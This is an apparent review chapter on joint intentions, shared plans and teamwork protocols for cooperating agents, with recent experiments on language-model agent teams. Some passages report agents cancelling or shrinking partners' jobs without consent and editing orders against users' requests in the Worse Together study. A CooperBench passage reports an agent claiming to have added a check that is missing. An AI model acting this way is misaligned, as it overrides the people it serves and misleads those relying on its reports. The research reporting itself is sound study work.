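There is no over-refusal without tools, since the models can't serve any of the requests. Rewriting looks best in the table, although it raised over-refusal by 5 points in the setup with a memory. It also doesn't change the tool calls, so the user learns that no reminder is coming but still doesn't get one.

None of the remedies reliably got models to use their scheduler. Even excluding replies that mainly asked the user for details, the small models failed to call the scheduler for 7.6% of the promises that required it. The test is lenient because it checks only that the model called a suitable tool, so a reminder set for the wrong day would pass.

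The creditor in these experiments is always a user, but the test also applies to partners. If B runs only when another program calls it, it cannot ensure that it keeps its promise to warn A about a problem. A robot that takes on a joint persistent goal needs to be running, or able to wake itself, for as long as the goal lasts.

### Commitments that a partner can execute

Feasibility is easier to check if the promise is in a form that a program can read. Zhu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *GenCoord* with pairs of agents in Minecraft, a game in which players gather materials and build things. In one task, the first agent sees an order for a crafting table, but only the second knows which of them has to make it. The first agent should hand over planks if the second has to make the table, and the finished table otherwise.

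With GenCoord, an agent's message lists the steps it will take itself together with the steps it asks its partner to take. A fixed program checks that the two agents' proposals are compatible. If they are, it creates a pair of social commitments between the sender $s$ and the receiver $r$:

$$\mathrm{Com}(s,r,\top,H)\qquad\mathrm{Com}(r,s,H,T)$$

As with a request, one side has to commit first. The sender is committed to the receiver to make the handover $H$ unconditionally, as the symbol $\top$ indicates. The receiver is committed to the final outcome $T$ once the program has checked the receiver's inventory and verified that the handover took place.

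GenCoord's compact code made agreement faster. Small models with 0.8 billion parameters, trained for these tasks, completed all 128 test tasks whether they used the compact code, a more verbose structured format or ordinary language. The median time to reach a commitment was 2.3 seconds with the compact code and about 7 seconds with either of the others. The verbose format had the same content as the compact code, so the compact code was faster mostly because the models wrote less. A whole task took about 25 seconds with the compact code instead of 30.

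Agents also did better when they committed to several steps at once. On kinds of task the models hadn't seen in training, these agents succeeded 98.1% of the time, compared with 91.3% for agents that committed to one step at a time.

Fulfilled commitments are weak evidence that a team of agents is doing its job, because the agents may have committed to the wrong thing. Zhu and colleagues separately recorded whether agents fulfilled their commitments and whether doing so completed the original task. In one test, they deliberately gave agents the wrong feedback about who should do the crafting. The agents formed 403 commitments and fulfilled every one, but didn't complete the original task in any of 480 trials.

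The tests involved two agents, reliable messages and a world that only the agents could change, so they don't show what agents lose if something goes wrong halfway through a long commitment. GenCoord's pair of commitments suits a handover, where one agent finishes before the other begins. A and B have to lift at the same moment, so they would need a different pair, in which one robot is obliged to be at the cabinet before the other is obliged to do anything.

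### Whether a shared system prompt is enough

Many teams of language-model agents skip all of this. According to Bădică, Bădică and colleagues (2025), in *Contemporary Agent Technology*, such agents typically cooperate because they share a system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before it starts. For example, the prompt may tell several agents that they are expert researchers who should work together on a report about climate change. Bădică and colleagues add that no experiments support the claim that this will work, let alone work every time.

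A common prompt can supply part of a joint persistent goal: its content and perhaps the mutual goal at the start. But if each agent receives the prompt separately, it learns what the others want only if the prompt mentions that they received it too. The agents may also interpret the prompt differently. *Shared Understanding in Human-AI Teams* (2026) warns that writing a goal down doesn't ensure that participants interpret it compatibly or that it stays current. For example, if the prompt asks for a report that is both comprehensive and accurate, one agent may keep adding doubtful findings that another keeps deleting.

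The prompt helps less with persistence. A model that reads it may stay with the task and report any problem to the others, as the definition requires, but we have to test whether it does. *Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026) looks inside the model for evidence that an intention forms before the action begins, guides the same action in different environments, and lasts while the model carries it out. Instructions alone are poor evidence of such an intention, since telling the models in Tang and colleagues' experiment when they would run, in a paragraph of text, didn't get them to use their scheduler more.

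In Smith and Cohen's terms, a system prompt is closest to a request from the operator to each agent. Even if every agent accepts, each has committed only to the operator. An agent that finds the report impossible to finish would then have to explain this to the operator, but could leave the other agents working. To get closer to a joint persistent goal, the operator can have the agents accept their parts in messages to one another and report success or failure to the whole team. The agents also need a way to message one another that still works after one of them has finished its turn.

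## Dividing the task and fitting plans together

After A and B commit to moving the cabinet, they still have to decide who lifts which end, which way to go and when to start. A joint persistent goal keeps them working and reporting problems, but it doesn't divide the work. The theory of SharedPlans addresses these decisions. It grew out of research on how people collaborate in conversation, and *Collaborative plans for complex group action* (Grosz and Kraus, 1996) extended it to large tasks with many parts.

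### Recipes and shared plans

A recipe for an action is a set of smaller actions and constraints. Doing the smaller actions under those constraints amounts to doing the whole action. Each smaller action may have its own recipe, down to basic actions that an agent can perform at will. The robots' recipe might be to lift both ends of the cabinet at the same moment, carry it by the long route and put it down in the new office, under the constraints that they finish by noon and keep C's charger free. The constraints on the whole action also apply to each part, so neither robot may block the charger while doing its part.

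In Grosz and Kraus's main example, Kate and Dan agree to make dinner. Kate will make an appetizer, Dan will make lasagna, and they will make dessert together. Kate doesn't need to know how Dan makes his sauce, but both have to know how they will make the dessert. They have a SharedPlan for dinner when

1. they mutually believe that a certain recipe, perhaps an incomplete one, is the way to make it,
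2. each intends that they make dinner,
3. each intends that the other succeed with his or her part, and
4. there is an individual plan or a further SharedPlan for each part.

Nothing on this list requires Searle's special kind of intention. Grosz and Kraus argue that agents who meet the full specification will also show Bratman's three features of cooperation, including mutual support.

A plan is full when the agents have settled everything down to the basic actions. Until then it is partial, and most plans stay partial until some of the work is done. Kate may have decided to make mushroom puffs without choosing a recipe. Or she may have chosen a recipe without checking whether each step fits with her other plans, or without arranging for someone else to do a step she wants to hand over.

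Even a partial plan requires some knowledge. Kate must know some way of finding a recipe, such as calling her mother or looking in a cookbook, and she must be committed to finding one. Similarly, A can plan to carry the cabinet across the building before it knows the route, but only if it knows some way of finding the route, such as where to get a map.

### Intending to and intending that

Kate intends *to* make the appetizer, and she intends *that* Dan be able to make the lasagna. These intentions affect her planning differently.

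An agent can intend to do only its own actions. Intending an action commits the agent to working out how to do it and, at some point, to doing it. Grosz and Kraus also require the agent to believe it can succeed. They admit this is too strong, since people often intend things they may fail at, and would prefer to require only that success be likely enough.

An agent can intend that something be the case even if bringing it about is someone else's job. Kate therefore doesn't have to work out how to layer lasagna. But she mustn't plan anything that she believes would stop Dan from making it. If we leave out times and contexts, the rule is

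$$\mathrm{BEL}_x\,\mathrm{CONF}(\alpha,\beta)\;\Rightarrow\;\neg(\mathrm{INT}_x\,\alpha\wedge\mathrm{INT}_x\,\beta)$$

If agent $x$ believes that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ conflict, it doesn't intend both. Each can be an action that $x$ intends to do or a state that $x$ intends to be true. Suppose the kitchen has one lasagna pan, which Dan needs, and Kate is thinking of making spinach squares, which need it too. Her plan would conflict with her intention that Dan succeed, so she drops the spinach squares and considers mushroom puffs.

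Intending that Dan succeed also gives Kate a reason to help him. If his egg whites won't whip, she can discuss the problem with him. She can also leave the mixer free when he needs it and avoid asking him to plant the vegetable garden while he is making the dessert.

The distinction partly answers Velleman's worry that nobody can intend what isn't up to him alone. A intends to lift its end, which is up to A, and intends that the two robots move the cabinet, which isn't up to A alone. Velleman might reply that "intending that" is just hoping. But someone who only hopes that Dan's lasagna turns out well can still take the pan he needs, while intending that it turns out well rules this out.

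Hiring someone is different from sharing a plan. Suppose Dan gets a neighbour, Tony, to make the noodles in exchange for an evening of child care. Dan has to intend that Tony succeed, and should help him find somewhere to hang the noodles if necessary, but Tony doesn't have to care about the lasagna. If A merely paid B to lift the back of the cabinet, B would have no reason to mention that the cabinet looks too wide for the door.

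### From "carry the cabinet" to two subplans

Suppose at nine o'clock A and B both intend that they move the cabinet by noon and leave C's charger free. They haven't chosen a route yet. A proposes the long route, B agrees, and they now have most of a recipe. They still have to decide who lifts which end.

Robots A and B both want the front because their cameras face forward. Each has what Grosz and Kraus call a potential intention, an option that an agent is considering but hasn't yet checked against its other intentions. If the robots don't tell each other about these potential intentions, both will go to the front, because the rule against conflicting intentions covers only conflicts that an agent believes exist.

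If the robots tell each other their plans, both can see that with two robots at the front, nobody will lift the back. This conflicts with each robot's intention that they move the cabinet. One of them has to switch, but the rule doesn't determine which. If both switch to the back, they clash again.

A group therefore needs a procedure for choosing among proposed recipes, assigning the parts and settling competing claims to resources. Grosz and Kraus leave the choice of procedure to the designer. They mention a system in which a central organiser picks the team and the recipe and then gets everyone's agreement, but human groups often struggle for a while to reach consensus.

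In *The Dynamics of Intention in Collaborative Activity*, Grosz and Hunsberger make group decisions the centre of the theory. They define a group decision as an agreement that obliges every member to update its intentions to match. The group may decide to form a team, choose a recipe, fill in a detail such as the starting time, or assign a part to someone. For a partial SharedPlan, they also require each agent to intend that the group complete the plan.

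Grosz and Hunsberger add the rule that members, whether alone or as a faction, change their intentions about what the group will do only in accordance with a group decision. Otherwise, one person might settle on dinner at Martha's house while another settles on dinner at Larry's, and they would no longer intend the same thing.

Suppose A and B decide that A takes the front. The decision has these effects:

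| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Intends to | Lift the front at ten | Lift the back at ten |
| Intends that | B be able to lift the back | A be able to lift the front |
| Can decide alone | How to get to the front by ten | How to get to the back by ten |
| Needs a joint decision | Another route, time or end | Another route, time or end |

The rule prevents both robots from switching ends to accommodate each other, since neither may switch on its own. The rule resembles Gilbert's view that partners can't change their plan unilaterally, but a designer can adopt the rule without accepting her account of joint commitment. Grosz and Hunsberger also accept Bratman's view that people may start collaborating without first deciding to as a group.

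The rule works less well when a decision would take too long. If a trolley rolls towards the cabinet, A should stop first and discuss it afterwards. The owners could settle such exceptions before the robots start.

### Helping when B's battery runs low

At half past nine, B discovers that its battery will last for its parcels but not for the long route. It can no longer believe that it will be able to lift the back at ten. By Grosz and Kraus's definition, it therefore can't go on intending to, and part of the plan becomes partial again.

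A intends to lift the front, and it also intends that B be able to lift the back. The second intention gives A a reason to help B charge its battery, which the first alone would not. A can decide on its own to avoid giving B extra work, or to deliver B's last parcels so that B has time to charge. But if B needs until half past ten, they have to agree on a new starting time.

How much A should help B depends on the cost to A. A earns 4 by taking the long route and 2 from its parcels alone. If helping B costs A 1, A is left with 3, which is still more than 2. If it costs more than 2, A would earn more by giving up the cabinet. B's owner could easily exploit an agent that helped whatever the cost.

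The help also has to respect the constraints on the task. If the nearest charger belongs to C, A must not help B by sending it there. This protects C only because A and B included C's charger in their constraints, since intending that a partner succeed gives an agent no reason to care about outsiders.

### Collective intentions and commitments

A plan that depends on B can fail if B stops wanting to move the cabinet. In *Collective Intentions*, Dunin-Kȩplicz and Verbrugge (2002) deal with this by separating the intention that holds a team together from the team's commitment to a particular plan.

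A collective intention builds on each agent's own beliefs, goals and intentions. If A and B each intend to get the cabinet moved, they aren't necessarily a team, since each could intend this without caring whether the other does. A collective intention implies that all the members also intend the others to share it. The team begins with this intention and lasts as long as the intention does.

The team then needs a plan, and its members need commitments to carry it out. B may have a social commitment to A to lift the back. The team as a whole has a collective commitment tied to the plan. If a lift breaks down or a member drops its own intention, the team can replan and change its commitments while keeping the collective intention. This works better in larger teams, because in a team of two, if B loses interest, A has nobody left to replan with.

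The two theories give A different reasons to look after B. With a SharedPlan, A intends that B *succeed*, so it helps when B's battery is low. With a collective intention, A also intends that B *share the intention*, so it has a reason to act when B's interest fades, for example by offering B a larger share of the pay. Many joint tasks don't need this second intention. Employees of a large firm, for example, rarely care why their colleagues come to work. The second intention is more useful for robots with different owners, because either robot may get a better offer at any time.

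Neither theory is a program that a robot could run. Dunin-Kȩplicz and Verbrugge rely on mutual belief, although they acknowledge that it is hard to reach over an unreliable channel. They also note that no single method of automated proof in their logic performs well on all inputs. Grosz and Kraus offer their definitions as a specification for designers. SharedPlans are the better guide for dividing up a task because they specify which intentions each agent needs for each part.

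### Joint decisions with partial information

All these theories assume that partners can combine what each knows. *LLM Agents for Deliberative Collaboration* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language-model agents can do this when they share a goal but see different facts.

The researchers wrote 180 tasks, 60 for each of three settings:

- **Menu from numbers:** two agents choose dishes for guests. Each sees part of the data on ingredients and preferences, and together they see all of it.
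- **Menu from descriptions:** the agents read descriptions of the guests' preferences, which may overlap or leave things out.
- **Task allocation:** a leader and two workers divide up ten tasks. Each knows its own resources and some of the shared ones, and only the leader can make the final decision.

The agents talked for at most six rounds. They scored 100 for the best possible decision and 0 for one that broke a constraint, for example by using ingredients they didn't have. Each team consisted of copies of one model. For comparison, a single agent received all the observations, correctly merged, and decided in one round. The table gives average scores without mathematical tools for four of the seven models, with the team's score first and the single agent's second:

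| Model | Menu from numbers | Menu from descriptions | Task allocation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 95.6 / 96.7 | 56.0 / 90.7 | 80.3 / 91.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 88.4 / 97.4 | 78.5 / 92.5 | 53.5 / 79.8 |
| GLM-4.7 | 91.6 / 95.7 | 65.0 / 75.6 | 60.1 / 58.5 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 12.1 / 94.6 | 28.2 / 84.6 | 49.7 / 40.5 |

GPT-4.1-mini could plan a good menu once it had all the numbers, but two copies of it almost never planned one together. GPT-5.1 had trouble only when the facts came as descriptions. In that case, 40% of its teams' decisions were invalid and scored 0 because the teams couldn't make the menus they chose, while the valid decisions averaged about 93.

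In task allocation, teams of GLM-4.7 and GPT-4.1-mini did slightly better than the single agent. To find out why, Wang and colleagues gave every team member all the facts and still let them talk. With all four models, the team then beat the single agent, by 4 points for GPT-5.1 and 21 for GLM-4.7. They conclude that discussion gives agents a chance to notice and correct errors. This is plausible, but the single agent had only one round, and reviewing its own answer might have helped it as much as discussion.

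Agents also ignored good advice. In task allocation, some teams had a solver that computed the best allocation from an agent's estimate of the facts. GPT-5.1's teams would have scored 96.7 on average if they had followed the solver's last suggestion, but they preferred their own calculations, never adopted the suggestion exactly, and scored 76.1. DeepSeek-V3.2's teams made better use of tools, which raised their score from 53.5 to 80.6.

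The researchers tested only models from 2025 and switched off their internal reasoning to make the comparison fair, so newer agents may well do better. The agents also shared a single reward, unlike robots with different owners.

### One agent for everyone or one agent each

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026), a project of the Anthropic Fellows Program, studied agents that work for different users. It tested up to five recent models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba in 77 scenarios, usually with 20 runs of each. The users' requests competed for something they shared, but sensible compromises were possible. In one arrangement, each user had a separate agent, and the agents could message each other. In another, a single coordinator served all the users.

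The separate agents did worse overall in all four environments. These are the results for Claude Opus 5:

| Environment | What counts as success | Separate agents | Coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers share an overnight budget for running jobs | Value of finished jobs, relative to the best possible | 30% | 64% |
| Programmers share a queue for merging code before a deadline | Value of merged code, relative to the best possible | 81% | 92% |
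| Patients share a full clinic calendar | Urgent patient seen in time, displaced patient rebooked | 70.5% | 84.3% |
| Friends share a food order or a booking | One user's explicit request honoured | About half the coordinator's rate | About twice the teams' rate |

The remedies differed because the causes did.

As teams with a shared budget grew from four to sixteen agents, the proportion of agents that ever acted fell from 82% to 25% for GPT-5.6-sol and from 66% to 10% for Claude Sonnet 5, although the larger teams also had different jobs. No agent took responsibility for deciding which jobs mattered most. Adding a leader helped teams of every size, whether it controlled the jobs itself or only gave advice. When the researchers also told the leader to rank jobs by value, teams of four and eight did better than the coordinator, but the largest teams still had trouble.

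Some agents did take charge, but by cancelling or shrinking their partners' jobs without consent. Agents based on the GPT and Qwen models did this between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, while Claude Opus 5 never did. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than other runs of the same scenario, so a good group score doesn't show that the agents respected one another's work.

In the merge queue, the coordinator almost always merged the most valuable code first, but the teams often didn't. Teams of both Claude models reached 97% when they had a leader, a stated order of priority and an instruction to drop the last item. The leader wasn't necessary. Opus 5 agents did about as well when the researchers told them only the order, while Sonnet 5 agents also needed the instruction to drop the last item. This result comes from only five runs per scenario.

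In the clinic, the agents often had the information they needed but didn't act on it. When the facts about a patient arrived over several calls, at least one agent eventually had all of them for 80% of the patients Opus 5 failed to book in time. Many agents offered a later appointment instead of moving a routine one. Messaging each other didn't reliably help either. Opus 5's agents did better without direct messages, at 81.0% against 69.5% in matched runs, perhaps because they could still read shared patient notes.

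The most effective remedy was a set of instructions to give urgent patients a same-day visit, act on information about a patient even if it comes through another caller, and finish the booking before the call ends. Success rose to 95.3% for Opus 5 and from 65.3% to 91.8% for Sonnet 5. Both resulting rates are higher than the ordinary coordinator's, but a coordinator with equally clear instructions might also improve.

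**The shared order.** Agents placed orders before reading their messages. In 94–99% of completed orders, someone had sent the relevant request to the agent that placed the order, but that agent had the request in view only 47–67% of the time. Agents honoured 56–68% of the requests they had in view and 19–36% of those they didn't. They also edited the order against the user's request in about two-thirds to three-quarters of runs. Claude Opus 5 judged that the Claude teams made unfounded claims about people in more than half of their runs. It was judging its own teams as well as Sonnet 5's, and the researchers didn't check its judgments against human ones.

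Paliskara and colleagues reran the failed orders with different remedies. Chance alone rescued many of them, so the useful comparison is with an unchanged rerun:

| Change | Requests honoured, Opus 5 | Requests honoured, Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.5% | 30.3% |
| Only a leader can place the order | 47.4% | 29.4% |
| Nobody can place the order with unread messages | 73.1% | 62.3% |
| The same block, plus notes on each item and confirmation by its owner | 78.9% | 72.0% |

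A leader who hasn't read the messages is no better than anyone else. The block on unread messages works because the software enforces it. Written house rules against overriding others and ordering early also helped the Claude teams, but they still performed well below the coordinator.

A and B could use both kinds of remedy. Their owners can state priorities in advance, such as that keeping C's charger free matters more than saving time, without appointing either robot leader. Each robot's software can also prevent it from lifting while a message from the other is unread. Then, if B has written "I'm taking the front", A learns of the clash before lifting.

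## Monitoring progress and informing partners

Reading every message before lifting helps A only if B sends the messages A needs. Suppose B discovers that builders have closed the long route. The robots could still take the cabinet through the yard, so their goal is neither achieved nor impossible. If their joint persistent goal is just to get the cabinet to the new office, B has no duty to report the closure. It could head for the yard door while A waits in the corridor.

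### Committing to the plan as well as the goal

Jennings (1992), in *Joint Intentions as a Model of Multi-Agent Cooperation in Complex Dynamic Environments*, describes similar trouble with GRATE, a system he had built for groups of cooperating programs. When something unexpected happened, agents kept working towards a goal that one of them knew was obsolete, dropped a partner's request in favour of a more important task without telling the partner, or waited for results that no other agent was still producing. He concluded that the agents needed an explicit model of how to work together, including what to do when things go wrong, and called his model joint responsibility.

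Agents with joint responsibility commit themselves to a common goal and also to a common solution, which is the plan they have agreed on for reaching it. Each commitment has its own grounds for reconsideration, which Jennings and Mamdani (1999), in *Using joint responsibility to coordinate collaborative problem solving in dynamic environments*, set out:

| Commitment | Reasons to reconsider it | Usual response |
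|---|---|---|
| To the goal | The same three as for a joint persistent goal: success, hopelessness or the loss of its reason | End the joint task |
| To the plan | It won't lead to the goal, nobody can carry out one of its steps, or an agent hasn't done its step as agreed | Make a new plan or timetable |

In *Controlling Cooperative Problem Solving using Joint Intentions*, Jennings adds a fourth reason to reconsider the plan: the result of a step is already available.

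An agent that drops any commitment suspends its own part of the work and looks for a remedy. It also tells its partners what has changed, why, and what it proposes to do. B would have to report that the long route is closed, and could suggest the yard in the same message.

### Tests on an electricity network

Jennings tested the model in a simulation based on real software for managing electricity transport in northern Spain. Three agents work together to find a fault:

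- The monitoring agent receives messages from the network. It keeps checking whether the fault is real and whether the network has changed.
- The diagnosis agent makes a quick guess at which elements are faulty, then a slower and more accurate diagnosis.
- The blackout agent works out which part of the network has lost power, and the diagnosis agent checks its own result against this.

The job takes 68 processing cycles if nothing goes wrong. Jennings compared three ways of organising the agents. The responsible group followed his model. The selfish group made plans and commitments in the same way, but an agent that discovered a problem stopped work without telling the others. The implicit group formed no joint intentions. Its members pursued their own tasks and sent each other the kinds of data they knew the others used.

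He measured wasted effort as the number of cycles between the event that undermines the joint task and the moment an agent stops working on it. If the event happens at cycle 10 and an agent stops at cycle 15, the agent has wasted 5 cycles, however long it worked before the event. Even responsible agents waste some effort, because the monitoring agent checks the network in rounds of seven cycles and its partners learn of the event a cycle later.

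| What goes wrong | Who notices | Responsible group | Implicit group | Selfish group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The fault was only temporary | Monitoring agent | It tells the others, who stop | It sends them the data, and they stop | The others finish a pointless diagnosis |
| The network changes, which makes the diagnosis unreliable | Monitoring agent | It tells the others, who stop | It sends them the data, and they stop | The others carry on |
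| Too much data is missing for a diagnosis | Diagnosis agent | It tells the others, who stop | The others carry on | The others carry on |
| The monitoring agent's data feed breaks | Monitoring agent | It tells the others, who stop | The others carry on | The others carry on |

The implicit group did as well as the responsible one when an agent discovered a fact about the network, but no better than the selfish one when the discovery concerned an agent's own work. After the diagnosis agent gave up, the monitoring agent would have waited forever for a diagnosis, so Jennings had to add a time limit of 80 cycles.

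He then varied the chance that something would go wrong from 0 to 100% and averaged each result over 100 runs. The selfish group wasted the most effort. The responsible group wasted the least by a clear margin, and its advantage grew as problems became more likely.

The comparison with the selfish group is the most informative because the two groups differed only in whether an agent reported a problem. But the measure of wasted effort excludes the effort of making the plan and sending the reports. It may also include some effort that wasn't wasted, since Jennings accepts that when the data feed breaks, the other two agents might reasonably continue their diagnosis in case the network stays the same.

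In another test, Jennings interrupted the agents with extra tasks that made them late. Responsible agents announced their delays, so their partners could do something else in the meantime. Implicit agents waited idly for results, and their joint task took longer and used more resources. Jennings had made the agents' tasks more dependent on one another for this test, and he says the difference would be smaller in the original scenario.

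Following the model required little extra processing. Jennings limited how many coordination rules each agent could apply per cycle. The responsible group was noticeably slower than the implicit one only when this limit was below five.

The responsible group was much slower to start, however. The first agent in the implicit group began work at cycle 7, whether messages took one cycle or 15 to arrive. The responsible group began at cycle 19 when messages took one cycle and at cycle 131 when they took 15, which is a long wait for a job of 68 cycles. It started late because its agents negotiated their team, their roles and the time of each step from scratch. Jennings points out that a designer could settle much of this in advance. Robots that do the same job every day could therefore follow a fixed plan and still report problems, which would give them most of the benefit without the slow start.

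### Monitoring and replacing team members

A duty to report problems doesn't help if the agent with the problem can't report it. Tambe's *Towards Flexible Teamwork* describes a team of simulated helicopter pilots that waited indefinitely for a report from its scout, which had crashed into a hillside. A duty to inform would have prevented a different failure in another run, when the commander finished fighting and flew home without telling the others.

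At first, the developers added a special coordination plan for each failure, but new failures kept appearing. Tambe therefore wrote STEAM, a set of 283 general rules for teamwork that agents can use in different domains.

STEAM builds a hierarchy of joint intentions. For the helicopters, the highest joint intention is to carry out the mission. While they have this intention, they may form another to engage the enemy, and each pilot then forms an individual intention to use its weapons. A step that involves only some of the pilots requires a joint intention only among those pilots. STEAM's hierarchy can have more levels than Jennings's model, which has one joint goal and one joint plan.

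A shared step begins with Smith and Cohen's exchange of request and acceptance. The leader makes the request and repeats it if the answers don't arrive in time. An agent can end a shared step only by establishing a mutual belief in the team that the step is over. Its report also includes whatever the team needs for the next step. For example, a pilot who sees a tank reports that the team must abandon its flight plan and gives the tank's position so that the others can avoid it.

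Team members don't have to follow the details of one another's work. They only have to know whether each member can perform its role and how the roles fit together. The designer describes this with three relationships:

- **AND:** the step succeeds only if every role succeeds. Scouting a position while the others wait is such a step, because it needs both the scouts and those who wait.
- **OR:** the step can go on as long as at least one role succeeds. An attack can continue until every pilot has run out of ammunition.
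- **Dependency:** one member can perform its role only if another performs its own. Pilots flying in formation all depend on the lead helicopter.

A step can combine these relationships. If it requires role 3 and either role 1 or role 2, the team can lose the member in role 1 but not the one in role 3. The pilots detect a failure from signs such as a wrecked helicopter. Simulated footballers have no such obvious sign, so they must infer from a teammate's movements whether that player is, for example, running to receive a pass.

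When a failure makes a step impossible, the team forms a joint intention to repair it. If the cause is the loss of one critical role, repair works like this:

1. Each member looks for an agent or subteam that has the necessary abilities, including itself.
2. It rules out any candidate whose present role is also critical.
3. A remaining candidate takes over the role and announces this to the whole team.
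4. The candidate gives up its old role.

If nobody can take over, the team treats the step as a complete failure. The helicopters then fly home together.

Suppose B breaks down while carrying the cabinet. A can't take over B's end because A's end is just as critical. With only two robots, the best A can do under these rules is to stop and put the cabinet down. Adding a third team member with nothing critical to do makes the team more robust, because it could replace B.

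### When a message is worth its cost

The helicopters begin and end many shared steps. Reporting all of them takes time, and radio messages can be dangerous near an enemy. STEAM agents therefore weigh the drawbacks of sending a message against the expected harm of staying silent.

Let $\tau$ be the probability that the partners don't already know some fact, $C_{mt}$ the loss if they end the step at different times because of this, and $C_c$ the cost of a message. If ending the step properly is worth $R$ to the team, sending a message leaves it with $R-C_c$ and silence leaves it with $R-\tau C_{mt}$ on average. An agent should therefore send the message if

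$$\tau C_{mt}>C_c$$

Pilots flying in clear weather don't announce that they have reached a point on their route, because the others can see this and little would go wrong if they missed it. They do announce an enemy tank, even though the others have probably seen it too, because the loss would be large if they hadn't.

Suppose A and B must take the cabinet through the yard gate because every other route is closed or blocks C's charger. B goes ahead and finds the gate locked for the day, so the task is hopeless. B thinks there is a 0.6 chance that A doesn't know, in which case A would wait by the cabinet and lose 2 in earnings. The expected loss from silence is 0.6 × 2 = 1.2. B should therefore send a message if it costs 0.1 but not if it costs 1.5, as it might if B had to drive back into radio range and lose work of its own.

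The theory of joint persistent goals requires B to inform A in both cases. Tambe argues that the cost rule doesn't necessarily violate the theory, because the theory requires agents to aim at mutual belief but doesn't say they must send messages to reach it. This is a good reply when everyone can see the fact for themselves. It doesn't cover the locked gate case, since A will probably stay unaware and the theory makes no exception for messages with a high communication cost.

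Tambe's rule is better when messages are expensive or risky and the sender can estimate what its partners know. Sending the message that costs 1.5 would leave the robots 0.3 worse off on average. The unconditional duty is better in other conditions:

- **Messages are cheap.** If a message costs 0.1 and A could lose 2, B should stay silent only if it is at least 95% sure that A already knows. Working out the probability is then hardly worth the trouble.
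- **The estimates are poor.** STEAM uses only "low", "medium" and "high", takes the costs from the designer, and assumes that teammates in the same place see the same things. If A would actually lose 10 because it has turned down other work, the expected loss is 6, and B's silence is a serious mistake.
- **Silence has to be informative.** If B always reports a locked gate, and its messages reliably arrive, A can treat silence as a sign that the gate is open. If B reports only when it seems worthwhile, A can't.
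- **The agents have different owners.** The rule counts costs to the team. B pays the 0.1 and A avoids the loss, so a B that cared only about its own earnings might never send the message. A's owner can check whether B sent a required report, but not whether B's estimate of 0.6 was honest.

A and B should therefore have a duty to inform each other in ordinary conditions. Their owners should agree beforehand on exceptions for messages that take a lot of resources to send. One sensible exception would let B delay its report until it is back in radio range, as long as it still sends one.

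B might also be unsure whether the task is hopeless. Let $\delta$ be the probability that it is, and $C_n$ the nuisance cost of a false alarm. B should announce the end of the task only if

$$\delta\tau C_{mt}>C_c+(1-\delta)C_n$$

If B sees the gate from a distance and thinks there is a 0.5 chance that it is locked, the left side is 0.5 × 1.2 = 0.6. Sending a message counts for 0.1 and a false alarm for 2, so the right side is 0.1 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.1. The left side is smaller, so B shouldn't call off the job, but STEAM also lets it warn A that the gate may be locked. A warning helps less than a definite report when the gate is locked, but it doesn't make A give up unnecessarily.

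### How STEAM performed

Tambe used STEAM in three simulated domains: one with up to eight attack helicopters, one with up to sixteen transport and escort helicopters, and RoboCup football with eleven players. The transport pilots could reuse all 283 rules and needed no new ones for coordination. The football team used only 110, mostly because its players couldn't yet recognise what others were doing on the field. By then, the helicopter teams had taken part in about ten military exercises, and the experts who set their missions had evaluated them favourably. These results show that general rules can work in different domains, although the amount of reuse doesn't measure how well a team performs.

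To test the message rule, Tambe compared a balanced team that followed it with a cautious team that always communicated and a reckless team that did so only when the possible loss was high. Each team of four attack helicopters flew under six sets of conditions:

| Team | Messages | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced | More in poor visibility, fewer when messages cost more | Completed all six missions |
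| Cautious | About 10 to 20 times as many as the balanced team | Completed all six missions |
| Reckless | Very few | Failed; in the normal case it got stuck on the way |

The cautious team's messages also used so much computing power that the simulation fell behind real time when the team had more than six attack or seven transport helicopters.

In one transport mission, the reckless team succeeded with only one or two messages, far fewer than the balanced team sent. But only the balanced team coped when the transports arrived late at the meeting point. Its extra messages, which had seemed unnecessary in the first mission, helped when the plan went wrong.

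The cautious team can reasonably represent agents that always inform one another. It did its job as reliably as the balanced team, so the only argument for the message rule is its lower cost. The same person also designed all these agents and gave them the same costs.

### When partners don't use what they hear

STEAM's calculation assumes that the recipient knows a fact once a message about it arrives. This is doubtful for language-model agents. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested pairs of coding agents that had to add features to the same software.

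The researchers made 652 tasks from 12 open-source libraries in four programming languages. In each task, two agents each had to implement one feature, and neither could see the other's instructions. They worked at the same time in separate workspaces and could send each other messages in ordinary language. A program then merged their changes and ran the tests for both features, and the pair succeeded only if the merged code passed all of them. The features were compatible, but the researchers' own solutions for them conflicted in 77.3% of the tasks, so the agents usually had something to coordinate.

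Pairs of GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents succeeded in only about 25% of the tasks. A single agent that had to add both features succeeded about twice as often. The difference was largest for tasks of medium difficulty.

Larger teams did worse still. In a smaller test with 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. Some of this drop may come from the added work. If each agent added its own feature, as in the main test, and each feature independently had about an 83% chance of working, we would expect 57% success with three agents and 47% with four. The actual results were lower, which suggests that coordination also got harder.

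The agents spent up to 20% of their steps on messages, but pairs that could communicate weren't significantly more successful than pairs that couldn't. Messages helped most models avoid editing the same lines. When an agent's first message contained a plan, the pair's changes conflicted in 29.4% of cases, compared with 51.5% otherwise. Pairs without conflicts also mentioned specific files and line numbers more often. But agreeing where to work isn't enough. One pair divided up the lines successfully and still failed, because the agents never discussed which values their code should use.

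Khatua and colleagues read through 50 failed attempts to find out why the agents had failed:

| Cause | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong expectations of the partner | 42% | Both agents explain their plans, but one writes its code as if the other's won't exist |
| Broken commitments | 32% | An agent promises to add a check and reports that it has done so, but the check is missing |
| Poor communication | 26% | An agent asks which approach its partner prefers and gets no answer |

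These shares amount to 21, 16 and 13 attempts, so the ranking is uncertain. In the largest group, the partner had been told what it needed to know but didn't act on it, so poor communication, surprisingly, isn't the main cause. Software that blocks an agent until it has read its messages, as in Paliskara and colleagues' shared orders, wouldn't solve this failure to act, because CooperBench already put every message into the partner's next prompt.

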